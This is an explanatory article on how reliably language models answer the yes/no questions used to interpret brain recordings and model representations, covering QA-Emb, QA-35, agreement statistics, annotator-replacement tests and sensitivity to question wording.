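# Reliability of the Language Model That Answers Interpretability Questions

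## How answers to questions become claims about a representation

When a person listens to a story in a brain scanner, functional MRI (fMRI) records one number every couple of seconds for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. When a language model processes the same story, each layer produces thousands of numbers per word, called hidden states. Search software condenses a whole document into one list of numbers, called a text embedding. All three are representations of text, but their numbers aren't labeled. Interpretability research tries to establish what the numbers stand for.

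In one group of methods, researchers get the labels by having a language model answer a fixed list of questions about every text. The questions are in ordinary language and usually yes/no, such as "Does the input mention a specific location?" The researchers then look for a statistical relation between the answers and the brain recordings or hidden states. If a voxel responds more strongly to passages that got a yes on the location question, they conclude that the voxel encodes locations. The language model is given only the text, so it can affect the conclusion only through its answers, and the later statistics don't show which answers are wrong.

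The *answerer* is the language model that answers a list of questions, the *question set* is that list, and the *target representation* is the recording, embedding or layer under study.

### One text and three questions

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first step with three questions about the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health": is it about health, is it about politics, and does it describe research? The answers yes, no and yes become the row [1, 0, 1]. The rows for a few thousand texts form the *answer matrix*, with one row per text and one column per question.

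Some uses require no further step. For text retrieval and clustering, Oda and colleagues use the rows directly as embeddings, with up to 13,914 questions. A reader can see why two texts count as similar by listing the questions answered yes for both.

Interpreting another representation takes a further step, such as fitting a regression that predicts a voxel's response from the answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a regression over all the texts gives the voxel a baseline response of 0.2, adds 0.5 for a yes on health, subtracts 0.1 for a yes on politics and adds 0.3 for a yes on research. For the exercise sentence it predicts 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0. Health has the largest weight, so the researcher writes that the voxel is selective for language about health. A wrong no on the health question would lower this one prediction to 0.5, which matters little. Wrong answers matter more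 when the regression is fitted, because texts about health are then counted as texts about something else. Enough such mistakes change the health weight and therefore the claim.

### Predicting the representation or predicting the answers

The analysis can run in either direction. An *encoding model* predicts the target representation from the answers. Write $a_{ij}$ for the answer to question $j$ about text $i$, and $y_{iv}$ for one number in the representation of that text, say the response of voxel $v$. With $m$ questions the prediction is

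$$\hat{y}_{iv} = b_v + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{jv}\, a_{ij}$$

where $b_v$ is the baseline and $w_{jv}$ the weight of question $j$ in voxel $v$. Most work of this kind uses ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_{iv} - \hat{y}_{iv})^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_{jv}^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, two questions with nearly the same answers can get very large weights of opposite sign.

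A *probe* runs the other way. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a classifier that learns to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. Here the property is the answer to one question, and the simplest probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(a_{ij} = 1 \mid y_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-c_j - \sum_v u_{jv}\, y_{iv}\right)}$$

Neuroscientists call this a decoding model. *One Question at a Time* (Cammarota, Ferrante and Toschi) builds a space of 214 yes/no questions about images and uses it as a readable intermediate stage in a system that decodes pictures from fMRI.

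Encoding and decoding support different claims. *The right tool for the right question* (Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup, 2017) explains that an encoding model treats each neural variable separately, while a decoding model uses all of them jointly. A probe, which is a decoding model, can therefore succeed on information spread so thinly that no single voxel has a notable weight. A probe for "location" also works if the location answers correlate with anything in the representation, such as descriptions of scenery, whereas an encoding model that includes a scenery question has to divide the credit between the two questions. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the brain or model under study uses the information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives this possible lack of a causal connection as the main criticism of decoding.

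Errors in the answers also enter an encoding model through its predictors, but a probe through its labels. The probe learns from these labels and is usually scored against labels from the same source, so a probe that matches 95 per cent of the answers has learned to reproduce what the answering model says, whether or not it is correct.

### QA-Emb and QA-35

Encoding models existed long before the question-based kind. In recent years, they have usually used the hidden states of language models as predictors, which predict brain responses well but do little to explain them. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a successful fit establishes that the relevant information is linearly accessible in the hidden states, but not which of thousands of components carry it. Question-based models replace those components with named predictors.

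*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language neuroscience under the name QA-Emb. Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 generated 674 candidate questions from six prompts, some of which called for knowledge of neuroscience and some of which included sentences from the stories. The answerer was a pair of small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, whose answers the researchers averaged. For every word in a story, it received the ten preceding words and a question. The researchers resampled the answers to the timing of the scanner, added time-lagged copies because the fMRI signal trails the words by several seconds, and fitted a ridge regression.

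The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word windows, and asking 674 questions about each produces about 104 million answers, so nobody can check such a matrix by hand.

Benara and colleagues used an elastic net, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, to select 29 questions for a model that a person could read. In one participant, this model's predictions correlated at 0.122 with brain responses to stories outside the training set, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000, an older interpretable set of 985 word statistics.

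*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, QA-35. It keeps the ten-word windows, but each question now stands for a hypothesis about the brain. For example, "Does the input mention time?" represents the idea that some areas respond selectively to language about time. The researchers wrote many example questions by hand and had GPT-4 extend them to 606 candidates. An ensemble of language models answered these, and stability selection, which looks for predictors that recur across repeated fits to subsamples of the data, reduced them to 35. The resulting model reached an average test correlation of 0.097 in the three original participants. With all the training data, it predicted responses 12 per cent better on average than the hidden states of LLaMA models.

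These correlations are low in absolute terms. The reviewer of QA-35 in *Open reviews* (2026) therefore asks for the raw values beside every percentage, and also points out that QA-35's advantage over LLaMA is not universal, since LLaMA clearly does better in one of the three participants. The reviewer still accepts that QA-35 performs about as well as the hidden states and is easier to interpret, which is all that the claims about brain regions require.

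### What a weight means

Singh and colleagues interpret the weights as maps of selectivity. If a voxel is selective for language about locations, the location question should have a high weight there. In their maps, that question has high weights in three regions that earlier research had tied to places.

In the formula, a question's weight is only the difference in predicted response between two texts that have different answers to that question and the same answers to all the others. The weight therefore depends on what else is in the question set. QA-Emb's final 29 questions include both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?". These two rank last by average absolute weight, at 0.547 and 0.545 relative to the top question, which asks whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief. But ridge regression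 splits weight between nearly identical columns. If the two weights have the same sign in most voxels, a single location question could have scored up to about 1.09, above the top question. The low rank of location is therefore only weak evidence that location matters little to the brain.

This happens even when every answer is correct.

### Inaccurate answers, unstable answers and ill-fitting questions

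Both papers name two main limitations of the method: its many model calls take a lot of computation, and it needs accurate answers. Benara and colleagues write that wrong answers make the explanation less faithful, while Singh and colleagues write that they make the encoding model lose its interpretability. Both papers recommend strong answerers and test how well their own perform. A stronger answerer can fix some of the possible problems, but not all of them.

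An answer is inaccurate when it differs from the *reference answer*, usually the one human annotators agree on. An answerer is unstable, or inconsistent, when its answer changes without a relevant reason, such as when the question is merely reworded. A stable answer can still be inaccurate. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), a related method in which language models rate words on 65 semantic properties, always uses the model's most probable output, so repeated runs give the same rating whether or not it is accurate.

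Unstable answers imply a minimum error rate. If two wordings of a yes/no question mean the same thing but produce different answers for 10 per cent of the texts, one answer must be wrong in each of those cases, so the average error rate over the two wordings is at least 5 per cent. QA-Emb's pair of location questions could be used for this test, since "mention" and "reference" hardly differ in meaning. Averaging over several models and prompts, as Benara and colleagues did, reduces this instability but does not remove errors that all of them share.

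Some questions have no settled reference answer. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by ambiguity in the task, which are largely unavoidable, from errors caused by the model, which better training or settings can reduce. Ten-word windows create a good deal of ambiguity, because many of QA-Emb's questions ask about "the sentence" while the answerer receives a fragment that may start and stop mid-sentence. If the word "if" falls just before the window, annotators would need a convention for whether the window includes a conditional clause before anyone could score the answer. The person in the scanner, by contrast, has heard the whole story up to that point. Kolling and colleagues showed, with 921 participants, that people's ratings of a word's properties shift with the surrounding sentence. But their brain predictions gained little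 from longer contexts, and they too settled on ten preceding tokens (words or pieces of words), so short windows may do less harm than one would expect.

A question can describe the representation poorly even when the answerer gets it right every time. The review in *Open reviews* argues this geometrically. The 35 questions are one set of axes for describing what a voxel responds to, and rotating those axes changes all the weights but leaves the predictions the same. If $A$ is the answer matrix, $W$ the weights and $R$ a rotation, then $AW = (AR)(R^{-1}W)$. Axes that correspond to English questions are convenient for the experimenter, but nothing in the fit shows that the brain uses them. The reviewer's example is early visual cortex, which has positive weights for questions about sensation, texture and introspection even though people are only listening to stories.

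The question set may also lack the property that matters. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, searched the left hemisphere for voxels that respond to hard-to-process sentences. They found that surprisal alone, a measure of how unexpected the words are, predicted those voxels' responses as well as surprisal combined with features from a language model's hidden states. Neither QA-Emb nor QA-35 measures surprisal. QA-Emb includes the question "Is the sentence grammatically complex?", and the map of weights for that question closely resembles the brain's language network. Complex sentences tend to be harder to process, so the question may be a proxy for difficulty. If so, a model that answered every question correctly would still produce the same map with the same misleading label.

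It can be hard to tell an ill-fitting question from a bad answer. Kolling and colleagues measured how much of the predictive power of the published QA-35 answers remained after accounting for simple grammatical features, such as parts of speech and parse-tree depth. In the lateral temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, two regions that earlier work links to meaning, QA-35 retained less than SCRIBE did and overlapped more with grammar, although the two methods predicted the brain as a whole about equally well. The questions may track grammar, and some plainly do, such as whether the text contains a proper noun. But a model that relied on grammatical cues to judge meaning when answering would produce the same result. The brain data cannot distinguish these two explanations; that requires comparing the answers with human ones.

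## Measuring agreement with human answers

The comparison starts with one question, a sample of texts, and people who answer the question about every text in the sample. Suppose for now that these people always agree, so that each text has a single reference answer. Every text then belongs to one of four groups. If the answerer and the people both say yes, it is a true positive (TP); if both say no, a true negative (TN). If only the answerer says yes, it is a false positive (FP), and if only the people say yes, a false negative (FN). Three ratios summarise the counts:

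$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

*Sensitivity* is the share of true yes cases that the answerer labels yes, and *specificity* is the share of true no cases that it labels no. The *positive predictive value* is the share of the answerer's yes answers that are correct.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Some of it is luck, since two people who fill in a form without reading the texts will also agree now and then. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

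$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The value of $p_e$ depends on $a$, the share of texts for which the answerer says yes, and on $\pi$, the *prevalence*, or share of texts for which yes is the true answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

### Rare properties

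For example, the answerer might be asked whether each of 1,000 ten-word windows mentions a specific location. We assume, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the windows do and that the answerer's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent.

| | Answerer: yes | Answerer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No location | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

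The accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent, but 90 of the 180 yes answers are wrong, so the positive predictive value is only 50 per cent. It is this low because the two groups differ in size. The model wrongly answers yes for a tenth of the 900 windows without a location and correctly answers yes for nine tenths of the 100 windows with one, which is 90 windows in each case. Chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.59.

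The rarer the property, the worse this gets. The next table keeps sensitivity and specificity at 90 per cent and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Kappa | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 | 99% |

In the last row, a model that never answers yes is more accurate than one that finds nine out of ten locations. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence together determine every other number in the table, so readers can calculate the rest if a paper reports these three, but not if it reports only accuracy.

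Agreement with human answers has to be reported separately for each question. A claim that a brain region encodes locations depends mainly on the answers to one question, which form one column of the answer matrix. The average over all columns can be high even if that column is inaccurate. If the questions in a set are true of 5 per cent of windows on average, always answering no gives an overall accuracy of 95 per cent.

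Real models differ this much from question to question. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compared six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with human annotators on ten datasets. On a dataset of skin lesion photographs, the models that can process images were good enough to replace a human annotator on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

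### How many human answers a rare question needs

Only windows whose true answer is yes can be used to measure sensitivity. If 10 per cent of windows meet this condition, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them. If the answerer gets nine of those ten right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a poor answerer from an excellent one.

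The usual approximation for the number of yes cases needed is

$$n_{\text{yes}} \approx \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

where $s$ is the expected sensitivity and $d$ the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90 per cent, give or take 5 points, this comes to about 139 yes cases. Finding them by random sampling takes about 1,390 windows at 10 per cent prevalence and 13,900 at 1 per cent. With a margin of 10 points the totals fall to about 350 and 3,500.

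The same windows can be used for every question, but people still have to answer each question about each window. Three annotators answering 35 questions about 1,390 windows would have to give about 146,000 answers. That is far fewer than the 104 million answers in QA-Emb's matrix, but more than most laboratories would collect for a check.

Sampling separately from the windows the answerer marked yes and those it marked no requires fewer human labels. In the example above, half of the yes windows contain a location, compared with a tenth of all windows, so labelling 200 of them gives the positive predictive value to within about 7 points. A sample of 200 no windows would contain only two or three missed locations, and the estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on that count, falling from 92 per cent with two misses to 81 per cent with five. Most of the human effort should therefore go into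 checking the no answers, even though nearly all of them are correct.

### QA-Emb on 54 datasets

Benara and colleagues checked their answerers on an existing collection of 54 binary classification datasets rather than on podcast windows. Each dataset pairs texts with human labels for one yes/no question. The collection's compilers wanted a wider and more realistic range of questions than traditional language-processing benchmarks offer. Benara and colleagues tested the three models from the brain study (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4) and GPT-3.5. The paper plots accuracy separately for each dataset.

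All four models were fairly accurate on average, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. But accuracy varied widely across datasets and fell to near chance on a question about mathematics research. Benara and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of the tasks and their choice not to write a special prompt for each one.

They also argue that the test is harder than the models' task in the brain study, because the questions about podcasts are simpler and the windows have only ten words, while the texts in the datasets average more than 50 words and sometimes exceed 1,000. The argument is reasonable for questions about whether a text mentions something, since a place name is easier to find among ten words than among a thousand.

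Other questions, such as those about tone, intention or belief, are harder to answer from a short text. A 50-word hotel review usually contains several signs that the writer was unhappy, so a model can miss two of them and still answer correctly. A ten-word excerpt may contain one weak sign or none. QA-Emb's top-weighted question, which is about skepticism, is also harder to answer from a short text.

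Shortening the text also changes how often the correct answer is yes. Suppose each ten-word window has a 4 per cent chance of naming a place, independently of its neighbours. A 50-word text then has about an 18 per cent chance. If a model had 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity at both lengths, 67 per cent of its yes answers would be correct on the long texts, but only 27 per cent on the short ones. So even if the models have the same sensitivity and specificity on windows as on the 54 datasets, their yes answers can be much less reliable. The test is decent evidence that these models can answer varied yes/no questions, but it doesn't give an error rate for any column of the answer matrix. Estimating those rates requires people to answer the same questions about a sample of the same windows.

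### When people disagree

So far every text has had one correct answer. In practice annotators disagree, and an answerer's score means little until one knows how much.

Calderon and colleagues include a dataset that is close to the question-based setting. Four trained annotators answered yes/no questions about how articles on climate change frame their subject, with three possible labels. Any two of them agreed on 79 per cent of items, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.57. GPT-4o matched the majority label 80 per cent of the time. Compared with the human figures, this suggests that the model does about as well as a person on questions that people find hard, rather than that it gets 20 per cent of them wrong. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because agreeing with a majority is usually easier than agreeing with one other person. Mistral-7B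 and Llama 3.1, newer versions of the small models in QA-Emb, matched the majority on only 66 per cent of items. On these questions, the choice of answering model mattered more than it appeared to on the 54 datasets.

A majority label is a good reference answer when annotators disagree because of occasional mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of texts have a property, and each annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 98 per cent and makes mistakes independently of the others. Only a third of one annotator's yes answers would be correct. If three people annotated every text and the majority decided, 89 per cent of the yes labels would be correct. Two of these annotators would have a kappa of only about 0.32 with each other, so a low kappa on a question about a rare property doesn't show that the question is vague.

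When a question is open to interpretation, the majority label discards how much people disagreed. A question that splits five people three to two in favor of yes gets the same label as one where all five say yes. The alternative is to score the model against the distribution of human answers. In the three-to-two case, a yes would then score 0.6 and a no 0.4, instead of 1 and 0. The highest possible average under this rule is the average share of people in the majority, which is below 1 if people disagree on any question.

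Which of the two is right depends on the claim. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between annotation that aims to capture the signal people share and annotation that studies how they differ. Testing a claim that a brain region responds to place names requires the shared signal. The choice is less clear for skepticism, because each brain recording comes from one person, who may have heard a remark as skeptical when most annotators did not. QA-Emb's results come from three such people. If the annotators split evenly on many windows, even answers that match the majority perfectly will poorly describe what a particular listener heard.

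### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Accuracy and kappa have no natural threshold for deciding whether a model is good enough. Calderon and colleagues propose the *alternative annotator test*, which a model passes if it agrees with a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 annotated items.

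The method leaves out each annotator in turn. For every text, it scores both the model and the left-out annotator by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer. Suppose annotator A says yes, while B, C and the model say no. With A left out, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and A agrees with neither, so the model scores higher. With B left out, the model and B each agree only with C, so they tie.

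Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if a significance test supports

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after correcting for multiple tests. On the climate articles, GPT-4o beat all four annotators, Llama 3.1 beat two and Mistral-7B beat one, so only Mistral-7B failed. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt.

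The basic version has a serious weakness with rare properties, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 windows, ten of which contain a location. A model that always answers "no" ties with each expert on 90 windows and loses on ten, so $\rho^f_j$ is 0.9 and $\rho^h_j$ is 1. The gap of 0.1 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so the model passes with a sensitivity of zero.

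Something similar happened in a dataset of machine-written summaries. Human annotators gave 89 per cent of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B did the same and passed the test on that question, while the other models gave the top score only about 30 per cent of the time and did much worse. But across all the questions in the dataset, Mistral's correlation with the human scores was only 0.12.

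Weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency fixes this. In the location example, a window with a location then gets a weight of 10, and a window without one gets about 1.1. The ten losses make up half of the total weight, so the gap grows to 0.5 and the model fails the test. Anyone applying the test to a question set should use this weighted version, because many of the questions will have a rare answer.

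The test of Omar and colleagues measures agreement across the whole group with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. The test draws three human answers for each text, computes alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer and computes alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within a margin in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.70, the disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.67.

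This version doesn't need the same people to annotate every text, so it suits large projects that divide the work among annotators. It also detects the model that always answers no. In the example with ten locations and three unanimous experts, replacing one expert with that model lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.46, and the margin is zero.

Omar and colleagues used this test in the most recent measurement of how well models handle annotation questions in general. They ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 per cent. The figure rises to 47 per cent if a pass with any of up to five prompting techniques counts, but this slightly overstates the models' performance because each one gets several attempts.

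Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of the 17 it could process. Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the model QA-Emb used, passed on 2 of 12.

The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. Every text model passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness, where the human annotators had the highest alpha, 0.90. Replacing one annotator with a model lowered alpha there to 0.61 at best. Even when high human agreement shows that a question is clear to people, a model may not be able to answer it.

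One of the image datasets has independent correct labels, so the test itself can be checked. People's answers were correct about 94 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Most annotation questions have no such labels, and comparing people's answers with the model's cannot reveal a bias they share.

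Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, but that binary labels need more. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, 100 items include only about ten yes cases. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. A more basic problem for an interpretability study is that nobody can say what a high weight would mean for a question on which people agree so little.

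Passing either test justifies using the model only where a researcher would have used one more annotator. GPT-4o passed on the climate articles even though it differed from the majority on a fifth of them, and passing doesn't show whether a regression can tolerate errors at that rate.

### Films and photographs

Researchers have used models that process images and sound to extend the method from stories to films and photographs. They check the answers in different ways, as two studies from 2026 show.

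Li (2026), in *Mapping the movie-watching brain with AI-derived semantics*, took films that 176 people had watched in a scanner and cut them into 293 overlapping clips of about 20 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every clip from 0 to 1 on 11 scales, including the presence of people, dialogue, threat and narrative progress. Li compared the model's ratings of 30 clips with human ratings and reports robust positive correlations across the scales, even for subjective ones such as threat.

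With only 30 clips, a correlation of 0.7, for example, would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85. A correlation is also unaffected by constant differences, so a model that rated every clip 0.3 higher than people do would still get a 1. If only a few of the 30 clips are threatening, the result for threat depends on those few.

Li also repeated the annotation four months later, with a prompt that asked for 30 scales instead of 11. The ratings on the original 11 correlated with the first set at 0.815 on average, so the two runs shared about two thirds of their variance. This is evidence that the ratings are stable, but not that they are accurate. Gemini's ratings predicted brain activity about as well as the human ratings did, and better in some association areas. This is encouraging, though a rating can predict brain activity well because it tracks something other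 than the property it is labeled with.

In the article's example of Gemini's output, a clip about a family-owned car dealership gets the maximum score for dialogue because a narrator talks throughout. According to the explanation for the social interaction score, the people on screen mostly pose or walk and don't converse much. So Gemini counted any speech as dialogue. Dialogue also had the largest overall weight in Li's encoding models, especially in regions that process speech. "Responds to speech" fits that result at least as well as "responds to dialogue", and is a weaker claim. Human raters could reveal the difference if they had a definition that separates conversation from narration. Li describes Gemini's ratings as an artificial reference, not a validated substitute for human semantic processing.

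In *Talking to the Brain*, Liu, Zhang and Nie (2026) asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to say yes or no to whether each of 80 kinds of object "can be easily recognized" in a picture. The pictures were about 73,000 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner and 5,520 frames from films that three others had watched.

Liu and colleagues mainly check the brain maps instead of the answers. The maps for questions about faces and buildings showed activity in two regions that decades of research have tied to faces and places. They take this as validation of the whole procedure. It shows that BLIP's answers about faces and buildings are good enough to recover a large, well-known effect. It is much weaker evidence for BLIP's answers about the 80 object categories, which don't include faces or buildings and some of which are far rarer.

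Comparing BLIP's answers directly with human ones would have been easy, because the photographs come from COCO, a public collection in which people have already marked the same 80 kinds of object. Calculating sensitivity and specificity for every question would have required no new annotation. The two sets of answers wouldn't match perfectly even if BLIP made no mistakes, because COCO's annotators also marked small and partly hidden objects that aren't easily recognisable. But the comparison would show which questions BLIP answers badly.

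For each category, Liu and colleagues randomly discarded images from the larger group until BLIP's yes and no answers were equal in number. This balancing relies on BLIP's answers, so it can't remove BLIP's mistakes, which matter particularly for rare objects. If an object appeared in 1 per cent of the photographs and BLIP had 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, only about 8 per cent of the images in the yes half would contain the object.

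## Sensitivity to question wording and prompt format

Contradictory answers to equivalent questions reveal some errors without human labels, and finding them takes only more model calls. Asking 35 questions in five wordings each about 1,000 windows takes 175,000 answers, which is very few compared with the number in a matrix the size of QA-Emb's.

The basic measure is the *flip rate*, the share of texts on which two ways of asking a question get different answers. For example, if a model answered QA-Emb's two location questions for a hypothetical 1,000 windows, the flip rate would be the share of windows on which its two answers differed.

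| | "reference": yes | "reference": no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mention": yes | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| "mention": no | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The answers differ on 60 of the 1,000 windows, a flip rate of 6 per cent, and kappa between the two wordings is about 0.69. But of the 140 windows that got at least one yes, only 80 got two, so 43 per cent of the possible locations depend on the choice of verb. This last figure is the most relevant one for a rare property. Of the 60 windows that flipped, 40 got a yes only from "mention" and 20 only from "reference". McNemar's test of whether this imbalance could be chance gives $(40-20)^2/(40+20) = 6.7$, above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84.

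Answers with a flip rate of zero can still be wrong. Suppose people find a specific location in 100 of the windows, and another answerer looks only for place names. It says yes to 60 of the 100, misses the 40 that describe a place without naming it ("my grandmother's kitchen"), and wrongly says yes to 20 others in which "paris" is a person. It gives the same answers when the question is reworded, reversed or repeated ten times. Kappa between wordings is therefore 1, but sensitivity is 60 per cent and a quarter of the yes answers are wrong.

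The mathematics dataset on which QA-Emb's answerers did worst is a real example of this. Its negative examples come from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and are full of numbers and notation. According to Benara and colleagues, the models answered yes to most texts, so they largely agreed with one another but scored near chance.

### Repeated runs

Any comparison of wordings needs a baseline, because some models change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. The usual cause is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word.

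Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three current models label texts for six contested concepts, such as protest and terrorism. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 ran at temperature 0, and a second run on different hardware reproduced about 99 per cent of their labels on four of the concepts. Claude Sonnet 5 ran without temperature control, and 8.2 per cent of 182 labels changed on a rerun. For news reports about assassinations, the rerun changed 12.2 per cent of labels and rewording the definition changed 12.1 per cent, so the rewording had no detectable effect of its own. For protests, the rerun changed 5.0 per cent and rewording changed 12.0 per cent, so the wording did affect the labels.

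Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran seven open models ten times at temperature 1 on classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Llama 3.1 8B changed its label at least once on 13 per cent of the texts on which three human coders agreed and 31 per cent of those on which they didn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1 and 2 per cent.

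The share of texts whose answer changes at least once grows with the number of runs. If a text gets a yes 95 per cent of the time, its answer differs between two runs with a probability of 9.5 per cent, but changes at least once in ten runs with a probability of 40 per cent. The rate at which answers differ between pairs of runs is therefore easier to compare across studies.

### Paraphrases

With $K$ wordings of a question, the natural summary is the average flip rate over all pairs:

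$$\bar{f} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{(k)} \neq a_i^{(l)}\right]$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the answer to wording $k$ about text $i$. The wordings have to mean the same thing, which is harder to arrange than it sounds: "Does the scene take place in a specific location?" is a different question from "Does the text mention one?". *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model write the paraphrases, with instructions to preserve the task and the permitted labels and to add no information, until each task had at least five versions. Someone should still read them.

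*Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, used GPT-5.4 to write three rewordings of a long set of instructions for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With these, between 11 and 16 per cent of 1,000 labels differed from the original. Mamaev and colleagues found average flip rates between paraphrases of 1.4 to 22.2 per cent, depending on the concept and the model.

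The low end of that range comes from hate speech, where Sonnet said yes to at most 3.3 per cent of the texts under any definition. The low figure is weak evidence of consistency, because two wordings that each get a yes on 3 per cent of texts can differ on at most 6 per cent, even if they never agree on a yes.

Older and smaller models can be much more sensitive to wording. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a location. At temperature 0, accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 39 to 76 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The best prompt for GPT-4o mini told it to examine the question and identify the type of answer expected. The worst asked what kind of answer someone who asks the question is expecting, which has no obvious flaw. These ranges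 probably overstate the problem for a set of yes-or-no questions, because six categories leave more room for error than two. However, Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to one of the models QA-Emb uses to answer its questions.

### Vague terms and added definitions

"My grandmother's kitchen" is a specific location under some interpretations but not others. A definition can settle the question if the answerer applies it. Mamaev and colleagues test whether it does by replacing one published definition of a concept with a competing one and comparing how often the answers flip with how often they flip between paraphrases. One definition of a protest requires at least three participants and another requires at least 50, so the answer for a report of a dozen people outside a school should change from yes to no, and it did in all three models.

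Across the six concepts and three models, changing the definition flipped 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as rewording it. For protest, changing the definition flipped 40 to 47 per cent of labels, while rewording it flipped 6 to 12 per cent. If the two rates had been equal, the models would probably have been ignoring the definition in the prompt and using a notion of protest from their training. The researchers chose many of the protest texts because they were borderline, so a random sample would give lower rates.

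For an interpretability study, the same test would be to give one answerer two definitions of "specific location", one limited to named places and one that includes any identifiable place. If many answers change, researchers who claim that a region encodes locations have to state which definition they used. They can also directly compare how well each set of answers predicts the region.

The text itself may also be vague. One way to test this is to allow a third answer, "cannot tell", and count how often models give it. They gave this answer for 9 to 63 per cent of the protest texts, depending on the definition and the model, mostly because news reports leave out facts such as the size of the crowd. A yes/no format forces a choice even when the text does not give enough information to make one. Ten-word windows leave out far more than news reports do, so the share of "cannot tell" answers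 could be high for questions about planning or belief.

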